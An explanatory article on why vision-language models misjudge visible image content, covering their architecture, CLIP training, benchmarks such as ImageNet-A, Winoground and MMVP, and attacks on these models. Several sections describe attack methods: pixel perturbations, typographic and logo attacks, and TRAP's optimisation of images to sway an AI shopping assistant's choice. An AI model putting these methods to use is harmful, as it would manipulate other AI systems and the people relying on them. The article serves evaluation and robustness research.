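# Semantic failures of vision-language models: finding image content that makes them err

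## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and either produces text or scores how well an image and a text match. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. A model that correctly counts four legs on a dog in an ordinary photograph still answers "four" after the photograph is edited to clearly show a fifth. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on five leading models of the time. All five scored 100% on unmodified subjects, but they averaged 2.12% on animals with one extra leg. The problem persists in the newer models that have replaced them. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a broader test, using images with altered numbers of parts such as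 ears, wheels and legs. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 97.5% on the altered images.

The models made mistakes about something that anyone can see and name, in pictures with no added noise. Finding out why requires some knowledge of how a model turns pixels into the word "four".

### From pixels to words

A typical VLM has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a connecting layer, and a language decoder, which is a language model that writes the answer. LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, is old but makes a good step-by-step example because it is among the simplest VLMs.

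LLaVA-1.5 takes a square image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper behind the Vision Transformer design that most encoders follow, gives the number of patches for an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and a patch side of $P$:

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

The image here is divided into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and a learned matrix converts these 588 numbers into one vector. The encoder also adds a code for the patch's position. Shrinking a larger image to the fixed input size loses detail. When a photograph 1,344 pixels wide is reduced to a quarter of its width, a leg 40 pixels across becomes 10 pixels across, narrower than a single patch.

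The 576 vectors then pass through the encoder's layers, where they exchange information by a mechanism called attention. From each vector the encoder computes a query, a key and a value, again with learned matrices, and combines them like this:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The dot product of one patch's query and another patch's key measures how relevant the second patch is to the first. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps these scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the first patch receives the weighted average of all the values. After many layers, the vector for a patch showing a dog's paw can carry information about the rest of the dog.

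The connecting layer, a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, converts each of the 576 vectors into the format that the language decoder uses for pieces of words. Researchers call the converted vectors "visual tokens"; "image vectors" means the same thing. The decoder receives them as a sequence, followed by the question.

The order of the sequence matters because each position in a decoder can draw only on positions before it. The image usually comes before the question. As Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, the words of the question can therefore look up information in the image vectors, but the image vectors get nothing from the question. The model represents the dog the same way whether the question is about its legs or its breed, and only what the question's words look up differs.

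At the last position, the decoder computes a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. So the model answers "four" when "four" is more probable than "five", whatever the reason. It has no separate counting routine. Some current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but without that step the model has to compute the count in a single pass through its layers.

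The decoder is usually a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text before developers attach the encoder. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one such training schedule. The team first trained only the connecting layer, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, collections of visual knowledge and text-recognition data. It then trained the encoder, connecting layer and decoder together on about a trillion more tokens. The text used to train such a decoder before it receives its first image presumably includes many mentions of four-legged dogs. A model's prior knowledge is what it has learned in training, from text or images, about how things usually are.

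### How current designs differ

Only one design uses 576 vectors. The table below shows how much the level of detail varies between models for an image of 896 by 896 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the counts for two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the count for Google's Gemma 3. The last column is calculated by division.

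| Model | Treatment of an 896 × 896 image | Image vectors | Side of the square each vector covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Shrinks it to 336 × 336, then cuts 14-pixel patches | 576 | about 37 pixels |
| Gemma 3 | Cuts 4,096 patches, then averages them in groups of 16 | 256 | 56 pixels |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Cuts 14-pixel patches, then merges them 2 × 2 | 1,024 | 28 pixels |
| Qwen3-VL | Cuts 16-pixel patches, then merges them 2 × 2 | 784 | 32 pixels |

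The Qwen models listed here produce more vectors for a larger image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 produce the same number for any single input. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that accepts images of different shapes and keeps the number of vectors within a chosen cap, which can be set from 70 to 1,120. A failure on a thin leg or a small logo may therefore depend on settings such as this cap as well as on the model. More vectors don't guarantee a right answer, though. Vo and colleagues tested each of their images at three sizes and found that size made only a marginal difference.

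Some designs also change the route from encoder to decoder. In LLaVA-1.5, the image enters the decoder once, at its input. Qwen3-VL additionally takes features from three depths of its encoder and adds them to the decoder's first three layers, so that fine detail from the encoder's early layers reaches the decoder more directly. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels into vectors, and the decoder does all further processing. Some commercial systems' designs are not public; *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed the architecture of Gemini.

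### Matching images to captions

Many vision encoders learn what to record about an image by matching images to text. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which reduces its whole input to a single vector, called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so one can compare an image with a sentence directly.

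The comparison uses cosine similarity. For an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling either vector leaves the result the same because the formula divides by their lengths.

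Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns from right pairings set against wrong ones. Radford and colleagues took 32,768 pairs at a time, computed the similarity of every image with every text, and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others, more than a billion mismatches per batch. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) writes out the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs it is

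$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_k)/\tau\big)}$$

and CLIP adds the same loss computed from the side of the texts. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption among all the captions in the batch. The number $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply a difference in similarity counts. CLIP learns it in training, within a limit that lets $1/\tau$ reach 100 at most. At that limit, a caption with similarity 0.30 is already about 148 times as probable as one with 0.25, since $e^{5}\approx148$.

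This loss depends only on how the true caption scores against the others in the batch. If the caption of a photograph is "our dog in the garden", the encoder has to register a dog and a garden. Captions seldom mention how many legs a dog has, so the training probably puts little direct pressure on the encoder to record the number. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, without task-specific training, was quite weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes.

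A CLIP-type model cannot write an answer, so a user who wants it to classify an image supplies candidate texts, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and takes the one with the highest similarity to the image. This method selects a candidate even when all of them are wrong. Putting each class name in a sentence like these, instead of using the name alone, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by 1.3%.

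LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. CLIP reduces an image to a single embedding, whereas LLaVA-1.5 keeps the grid of 576 patch vectors and passes it to a decoder that can write any sentence. The decoder has no access to the pixels, so it can use only the image information that the encoder has kept.

### Captioning and visual question answering

Most tests of models that write use one of two tasks. In captioning, the model describes an image. In visual question answering, it answers a particular question about one. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Blind Spot Navigation*, put both in a single notation:

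$$M(x, t_{\text{in}}) = t_{\text{out}}$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ is the image, $t_{\text{in}}$ is the text given with the image, and $t_{\text{out}}$ is the text the model produces. In captioning, $t_{\text{in}}$ is empty and $t_{\text{out}}$ is the description. In question answering, $t_{\text{in}}$ is the question and $t_{\text{out}}$ is the answer.

Captioning and question answering expose different mistakes. The caption "a brown dog on a lawn" is true of the five-legged dog, even though the model may have missed the extra leg. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" tests for that mistake directly and is easy to grade because it has one right answer, but somebody has to think of asking it. A caption can reveal an error that no one was looking for, for instance by mentioning a ball that isn't in the picture.

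### Pixel-level perturbations

There is an older and better-known way to make an image model fail, and it leaves the visible content alone. A pixel-level perturbation is a small change of pixel values, computed to cause an error and usually invisible to people. Let $x$ be the image, $t$ the question, $y$ the correct answer, and $L$ a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to $y$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

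$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(M(x+\delta,\,t),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_{\infty}$ is the largest change to any pixel value, so the constraint prevents every value from changing by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard method computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, reduces any change larger than $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and repeats.

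A bound that small seems to leave the attacker very little room. What makes the attack work is the number of values. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 of them, and the attacker can push every one in the harmful direction at the same time. To a first approximation the loss can rise by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which may be large even when every single term is tiny.

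Such an attack measures how vulnerable a model is to deliberate interference, which is useful for security, but it reveals little about which content is hard for the model. If the model says a four-legged dog has six legs after the photograph is perturbed, the picture still shows the same dog on the same lawn, and ordinary language has no name for what caused the error. Pan and colleagues object that the added noise carries no semantic information, so researchers learn that the model failed but not what in the picture is difficult for it. The result also would not help anyone predict how the model will do on the next unaltered photograph of a dog.

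### Where an answer can go wrong

The cause of an error may lie in any of three places between image and answer. One is the encoding of the image. If the vectors for a five-legged dog don't differ from those for a four-legged dog in any way that reflects the extra leg, the decoder can't recover the count from them.

The encoding may also be fine, but the decoder may fail to use it. The image vectors then represent the fifth leg, but the lookup from the question to those vectors misses it or gives it too little weight. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that on a third of the questions about art style in BLINK, a test of visual perception, the correct information was present inside the language model but not in its answer.

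The remaining place where a model can fail is the retrieval of knowledge. It may retrieve a fact that the picture contradicts. For example, it may report that a dog has four legs when the picture shows a different number. It may also fail to retrieve a fact that the question needs. A model asked what year the tower in a photograph opened may recognise the tower's details and still not produce the date.

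These causes can overlap in a single error. For example, a weak trace of the fifth leg in the image vectors might be enough for a right answer if the expectation of four were not so strong. The model answers "four" in each case, so the output alone does not show which cause produced the error.

Separating the first two causes is even harder in a model without a vision encoder, because no boundary between components marks where encoding stops. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that the early and middle layers of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 behave like an implicit encoder, and that the answer depends strongly on the vectors at the image positions up to layer 22. In Chameleon, another model without a conventional encoder, that dependence begins to weaken between layers 8 and 11, so researchers have to find where encoding stops by experiment in each model.

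## What makes a failure semantic rather than pixel-level

A photograph of a five-legged dog and a perturbed photograph of an ordinary dog can both make a model report the wrong number of legs. Only the error on the five-legged dog is a semantic failure. A semantic failure is a wrong answer that passes three tests:

- Someone can name the content that goes with the error, such as "a dog with an extra leg".
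- People answer the same question correctly from the same images.
- The error recurs on fresh images of that content, which played no part in finding it.

Content here means something in the scene, such as an object, a colour, a count or a relation between things. It needs a name because without one nobody can collect more images of the same kind. Checking the questions with people guards against unfair ones, and testing the model on fresh images guards against relying on a single odd photograph that it gets wrong for reasons no one can identify.

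### Measuring the failure

Every model makes some mistakes, so a few errors on five-legged dogs prove little. What matters is how much more often the model errs when the content is there. For content $c$, the measure is

$$D(c)=P(\text{error}\mid c\text{ in the image})-P(\text{error}\mid c\text{ absent, image otherwise comparable})$$

As an invented example, suppose someone suspects that a model misnames dogs in raincoats. The model makes 60 errors on 200 photographs of dogs in raincoats and 20 errors on 200 photographs of dogs without them. The error rates are 0.30 and 0.10, so $D$ is 0.20. Its standard error is about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28. With 20 photographs in each group and the same error rates, the interval would be about −0.04 to 0.44, which includes zero, so the raincoats might make no difference.

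Testing more kinds of content makes it more likely that one will show a large difference in error rate by chance. If a model errs on 10% of all images and none of 100 kinds of content affects it, the largest of the 100 differences will still be around 0.07 or 0.08 with 200 images on each side of every comparison. A researcher who reports that difference from the same images used to select it will report a failure that doesn't exist. Measuring the difference again on new images removes this error.

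Making the photographs "comparable" is harder. If every dog in a raincoat stands in the rain and every other dog stands in sunshine, $D$ combines the effects of the coat and the weather. One solution is to alter a single photograph. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, pasting logos and words into photographs to see whether these misled the model. A pasted logo also covers part of the picture, so they made a second copy with the same region blanked out and kept only photographs that the model still classified correctly in that copy. Any error that then appears with the logo is caused by the logo and not by the loss of what it covers.

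This control is stricter than most, but it usually makes the reported success rate higher than $D$ over all photographs, because the error rate without the logo is zero by construction on the photographs that remain.

### Errors of other kinds

Pixel noise fails the naming test because the scene is the same with and without it. But the research literature uses "semantic" more loosely. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a "local semantic attack" that makes a model talk about a cat when the picture shows a dog. The attack perturbs pixels so that the features matching the word "dog" inside a vision encoder shift towards "cat". Such papers use "semantic" to describe the error the attacker wants, whereas the definition above uses it to describe the cause. *V-Attack* reports that its attack is on average 36% more successful than earlier methods, but this doesn't show whether dogs are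 hard for the model.

Blur and compression are less clear-cut, since people can name them and often recognize the content despite them. But they are properties of the recording and can affect a picture of anything. If heavy compression adds the same number of errors to photographs of dogs with and without raincoats, $D$ for raincoats doesn't change. If an error appears only on compressed images, it is a failure of image quality, though it may affect some content more than other content.

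The definition also excludes images that people misread, such as one where a dog is only a brown smudge at the edge of a dark lawn. It sets no minimum for human accuracy, so a study should report that accuracy next to the model's. People scored near-perfectly in CounterCount, which leaves little doubt that they can answer its questions from the images, whereas a score of 70% would leave a lot.

The last exclusion is missing factual knowledge. A model that recognises a tower but can't give the year it opened has failed to recall a fact that isn't in the picture.

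### From generated digits to ImageNet-A

The idea of looking for natural inputs that cause errors is older than today's VLMs. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that a classifier is unlikely to meet computed pixel noise in use. They searched a different space. A generator network $G$ turns a short vector into a realistic image, and an inverter network $I$ turns an image back into such a vector. For an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, they looked for

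$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\;\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

In words, this is the nearest vector whose generated image changes the classifier's answer. Because the generator produces every candidate, the result tends to look like a plausible image, and a person can describe what changed. Dimming the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5 was enough to make one classifier answer 3. The search sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings to change the answer from "church" to "tower".

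The formula's condition is met whenever the answer changes, even if the new answer is correct. In some of the church pictures, the search turned a tree into a tower, so "tower" is arguably a fair answer. A definition of semantic failure therefore needs people to confirm the right answer for the changed picture.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched real photographs instead of generating images. Their dataset, ImageNet-A, holds 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how many photographs could share the same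 misclassification, and picked clear images by hand. The classifiers cut 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, and the later steps cut those to 1,452 and then to 80.

Ordinary classifiers of the time were at least 90% accurate on typical pictures of these classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90% by testing their own graduate students. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, they also found that, among other mistakes, the classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

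In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, with cluttered or unusual surroundings, such as a stingray lying on a shore. To test whether this explains classifiers' errors, they used ResNeXt-101 to label objects inside a system that first locates them, and accuracy rose from 7.43% to 22.31%. The background therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, but a good deal remains, because classifiers still did much worse than skilled people after Li and colleagues cropped the objects out by hand.

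A later paper, *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024), gives the usual formal definition of natural adversarial examples:

$$A=\{x\in S \mid O(x)\neq F(x)\}$$

$S$ is the set of realistic, naturally occurring images, $O(x)$ is the true label and $F(x)$ is the classifier's answer. The definition applies to individual images. A photograph belongs to $A$ even if no similar photograph causes an error, and even if most people would misread it too.

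A semantic failure is a tendency to err on a kind of content, so a low score on ImageNet-A doesn't establish one. Its photographs were selected because a classifier got them wrong, so the error rate on them doesn't estimate the error rate on new photographs of the same things. The dataset is more useful as a source of hypotheses. To test whether hummingbird feeders lead a model to report hummingbirds, someone would collect new photographs of feeders with no bird, along with photographs of similar gardens with neither feeder nor bird, and count how often the model reports a hummingbird in each set.

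### Fog, signs, illusions and persuasive pictures

Fog is a good test of the definition because researchers have treated it both as a pixel-level corruption and as semantic content. ImageNet-C, a dataset made by degrading existing photographs, groups weather effects such as fog with blur and digital corruption. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) lists "foggy" among the pieces of semantic information that can cause errors.

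Fog belongs to the scene, so a failure on foggy photographs can be semantic, but only if people can still recognise the animal. Fog also lowers contrast, so a careful study would include clear scenes with their contrast reduced by the same amount. If the model fails on those just as often, the problem is low contrast, and the failure shouldn't be labelled "foggy".

Misleading text is a much better documented case. A typographic attack puts the name of a wrong class into a picture, such as the word "dog" on a label attached to a cat. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) traces the finding to 2021 work on CLIP and notes that larger models such as LLaVA were expected to inherit the weakness along with CLIP's encoder. The words are in plain view, and a person who reads them still sees a cat, so this is a semantic failure. It counts as one even if an attacker added the label on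 purpose, because the definition doesn't depend on intent.

Qraitem and colleagues showed that the text needn't name the wrong class. They took about 87,000 logos, graphics and pieces of text from a web dataset and searched for those that pushed a model towards a particular answer. "Retirement" moved judgements of age towards "senior", and red-and-white designs moved guesses about location towards Japan. On photographs not used in the search, success rates reached 90% for single items and close to 100% for some combinations. Text worked best and graphics without text worked least well. CLIP was the most vulnerable model, and LLaVA and SigLIP (an encoder like CLIP but trained with a different loss) were moderately less vulnerable.

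These results easily pass the naming and recurrence tests, but whether they pass the test with people depends on the task. Anyone can tell whether a face is smiling, but many people misjudge a person's age from a face, the country shown in a photograph or the exact model of an aircraft, even when there is no logo. The blanking check tests whether the model can still read the picture, not whether people can.

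Two repairs help locate the cause. Qraitem and colleagues told the model about the text or logo in its instructions, or had LLaVA describe it first. This lowered attack success rates by up to 15%, a modest gain that was smallest for graphics without text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies components of CLIP-type encoders that respond disproportionately to written words and intervenes on them without retraining. This substantially improved several larger VLMs' answers to questions about images with misleading text. At least part of this failure therefore starts in the encoder, before the language decoder runs.

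Whether a model's error on an optical illusion counts as a semantic failure depends partly on whether people make the same error. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If a model says that one line is longer, the definition excludes the error because most people make it too. But if the figure is redrawn with one line twice as long as the other, a model trained on many copies of the famous version may answer that they are equal. People get this question right, so the model's error is a semantic failure if it recurs in new drawings.

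The hardest case is an image that someone has optimised so that a model will choose it. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) studies models that pick one image from several, as a shopping assistant might. In outline, its method shifts an image's CLIP embedding towards a flattering phrase such as "premium quality", redraws the image from the new embedding and checks whether the model now picks it. The paper tests this on three open models, starting from 100 deliberately unappealing images. The method succeeded on every image with every model, while the best alternative tested reached 36%.

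Each model chose among four images in 100 shuffled trials, and the attack counted as successful if the model picked the altered image more than 25 times. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the models always chose the altered image. Kang and colleagues report that success stayed high when they raised the threshold, so the effect is probably more than marginal.

It's doubtful that TRAP shows a semantic failure. A request for the most desirable image has no correct answer, so there is no error rate to put into $D$, though one could compare how often the model chooses the image before and after the change. It also isn't clear what changed in the image. If the new picture looks more luxurious, the model may be responding to visible content, as a shopper would. If people see no difference, as Kang and colleagues claim without reporting a test on people, then nobody can name the content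 and the method belongs with pixel-level attacks. Researchers could settle this by asking people to describe the difference and then testing whether the model also chooses new images with that feature.

### Whether resistance to pixel noise carries over

Developers can make a model more resistant to pixel-level perturbations by adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images. In its standard form, it chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

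$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L\big(M_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,t),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack described earlier, and the outer minimum makes the model do well even against the worst perturbation within the bound. This might also help the model cope with unusual scenes, because a model that no longer relies on faint pixel patterns might rely more on shapes and objects.

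The adversarial training formula doesn't guarantee robustness to semantic changes. With the common bound of 8, training covers only small changes to pixel values, whereas a white label on a black cat changes some values by 200 or more. In an early test by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A, against 2.17% for the ordinary version. Both models failed on nearly everything, and the gap was only about 37 of 7,500 photographs, so the result mainly shows that the training didn't help.

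Jia and colleagues examined this question in an April 2026 audit of 22 VLMs: four standard CLIP models, six "robust CLIP" models that their developers had fine-tuned on perturbed images, four SigLIP2 models, four PaLiGemma2 models (which use a SigLIP encoder) and four BLIP2 models (which connect an image encoder to a language model). They tested classification, outlining objects in an image, and visual question answering. For classification, they used ordinary ImageNet photographs and four difficult image sets.

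| Test set | What the images show | Accuracy stated in the audit's text |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached | Robust CLIP: 31.6% |
| ImageNet-typo | ImageNet photographs with misleading words added digitally | None |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | Robust CLIP: 34.17% |
| LangAdv | 1,000 generated pictures of animals in odd scenes | CLIP: 38.25% |

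*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) introduced the method behind the LangAdv images, which searches over the words of scene descriptions. Jia and colleagues report that robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A and RTA-100, and in most cases overall. They show standard CLIP's scores on those two sets only in a chart and don't state the size of the gap. SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the tests. BLIP2 was less sensitive to misleading text but outlined objects poorly, particularly on ImageNet-A and LangAdv.

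Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each answer give some idea of why. On pictures with misleading words, standard CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on the words. Robust CLIP's heatmaps were smoother, but the words still affected its answers.

The audit's accuracy comparison does not by itself show that training against pixel noise makes a model worse at difficult content in particular. If fine-tuning made robust CLIP a little worse at everything, its accuracy on hard images would fall too. Jia and colleagues describe the models' ordinary ImageNet accuracy as comparable, which counts against that explanation, but they also write that robust variants often lose performance on standard benchmarks. Subtracting each model's error rate on ordinary images from its error rate on hard images would help to separate the two explanations.

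These results have other limits. The LangAdv descriptions were selected in a search because they fooled a classifier more than 84% of the time, so low scores on LangAdv show that such pictures exist, not how common they are. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for ImageNet-A and LangAdv, and any mistakes it made would count against the models. Jia and colleagues mostly tested frozen encoders with a separate component attached for each task. For question answering, that component differed between families, so a gap between CLIP and SigLIP2 on that task may reflect the rest of the system. SigLIP2 also differs from CLIP in both training loss and data, and the audit doesn't show which of them helped. None of the 22 models is a leading commercial system of 2026.

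Other evidence suggests that the way developers use perturbed images in training matters. Li and colleagues list ImageNet-A accuracies of 38.09% for EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, and 44.70% for a version with adversarial images added to its training data. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports stronger resistance to attacks, with little or no loss of performance on clean images, after using perturbed images throughout CLIP's web-scale training and again when teaching LLaVA to follow instructions. Earlier robust CLIP models were instead fine-tuned briefly on ImageNet. The losses in the audit may therefore come more from that brief fine-tuning, which narrows a broadly trained encoder, than from adversarial training itself.

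## Different images that the vision encoder treats as alike

Comparing an encoder's embeddings of different images can reveal semantic failures faster than showing a model many images and checking its answers. Suppose an encoder gives nearly the same embedding to a photograph of a dog facing left and one of the same dog facing right. When asked which way the dog faces, a system that receives only those embeddings should give the same answer for both photographs, so at least one answer will be wrong. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) use the term "erroneous agreement" for cases where two inputs with different meanings produce the same output.

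High similarity is no error if the inputs really are alike, so the search also needs a reference encoder to show when they differ. With $f$ for the encoder under test and $g$ for the reference encoder, it looks for inputs $a$ and $b$ such that

$$\cos\big(f(a),f(b)\big)>s_{\text{high}}\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(g(a),g(b)\big)<s_{\text{low}}$$

This needs no labelled answers, and the full model never has to run.

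### A search through captions

Tong and colleagues built a system called MultiMon on this idea. It searches only texts, not images, and tests CLIP's text encoder, which many text-to-image models use to process their prompts.

The search compares every sentence in a collection with every other. Tong and colleagues used captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and sentences from SNLI, a language-understanding dataset. Their reference encoder was DistilRoBERTa, a small language model. The 616,767 MS-COCO captions formed about 190 billion pairs, of which about 2.1 million were erroneous agreements. From each collection, MultiMon takes the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those whose DistilRoBERTa similarity is below 0.7.

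It then prompts GPT-4 with these pairs to describe the kinds of difference the encoder misses. GPT-4 listed 14 patterns across the two collections. Without the pairs, it listed only two of the 14, so most of the patterns came from the pairs and not from what GPT-4 had learned about such models in training.

Finally, GPT-4 writes up to 82 new pairs for each pattern, and MultiMon counts how many have a CLIP similarity above 0.88. The table shows eight of the patterns.

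| Pattern | Example of a pair | New pairs above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The car is stopping" / "The car is not stopping" | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "A bowl with many apples" / "A bowl with few apples" | 98.7% |
| Timing | "A child opening a birthday present" / "A child about to open a birthday present" | 96.2% |
| Who does what to whom | "A girl pushing a boy" / "A boy pushing a girl" | 91.5% |
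| Presence or absence | "A sky with clouds" / "A sky without clouds" | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | "A cat sitting on top of a car" / "A cat sitting underneath a car" | 89.6% |
| Numbers | "Two children playing soccer" / "Four children playing soccer" | 72.0% |
| Actions and states | "A car driving down the road" / "A car parked on the side of the road" | 41.5% |

The other six were subtle differences in meaning (86.6%), near synonyms (65.9%), intensity (62.5%), the identity of the subject (62.2%), attributes such as colour and size (35.3%) and words with two meanings (1.2%). The new pairs test GPT-4's descriptions, and the description of words with two meanings clearly failed.

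"Success" here means only that two embeddings are close. To test whether this closeness causes visible errors, Tong and colleagues gave four text-to-image systems 100 MultiMon pairs and 100 pairs from a version of the pipeline that started from random captions. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which pipeline the prompts came from. The systems produced at least one wrong picture for 80% of the MultiMon pairs and 20.5% of the others.

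That is a large difference, but it doesn't prove that CLIP's embeddings caused all the errors. Negation and exact numbers may be hard to draw for other reasons. Tong and colleagues also tried 27 prompts from their paper's figures on DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with T5 instead of CLIP, and on DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder. About 70% failed on each. The prompts were few and came from figures that showed failures, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to CLIP. Tong and colleagues suspect gaps in the data used to train such encoders.

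These results also say little directly about LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, which don't use CLIP's text encoder.

### Attributes, relations and word order

Tong and colleagues note that other researchers had already found some of these patterns with hand-built tests. Winoground, by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), has 400 test cases, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". If a text encoder ignored word order, it would give both captions the same embedding, and neither image could match one caption better than the other. Models of the time did little better than chance.

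*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2023) introduced ARO, a benchmark that tests attributes, relations and word order separately. Each image comes with a true caption and at least one false caption made by rearranging the true one, for example by giving the road the colour of the house or having the grass eat the horse. CLIP and similar models often failed to prefer the true caption, which suggested that they treat a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words.

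A reader can reject a false caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues found that language models without access to the images could solve much of ARO and several similar tests, because the false captions were often implausible or badly written. A VLM could therefore improve its score by learning what sensible captions sound like. SugarCrepe's 7,512 test cases use fluent, sensible false captions instead.

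Winoground's design also prevents a model from scoring well by always preferring the more natural sentence. Each example has two images and two captions, and each caption is right for only one of the images. Such a model therefore gets one image right and the other wrong, and it scores zero if the test gives credit only when both are right.

### The same search with images

Tong and a different group of colleagues applied the method to images in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for pairs of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called these "CLIP-blind pairs". DINOv2 is an encoder that learns from images without captions, so it may preserve visual detail that captions leave out, such as the direction a dog is facing.

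The team examined the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model earns a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing between two options scores 25% on average.

People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance (25%) on pairs, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. The original LLaVA scored 5.5%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model usually gave the same answer to both images instead of guessing independently.

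GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

To test whether larger encoders would overcome these difficulties, the MMVP team built MMVP-VLM, a caption-matching version of the benchmark, and ran ten CLIP-type models on it. OpenAI's CLIP model with the smaller input size matched 19.3% of pairs, the best model matched 39.3%, and the largest, with five billion parameters, matched 33.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped only with colour and state. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score for that pattern by 6.7 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

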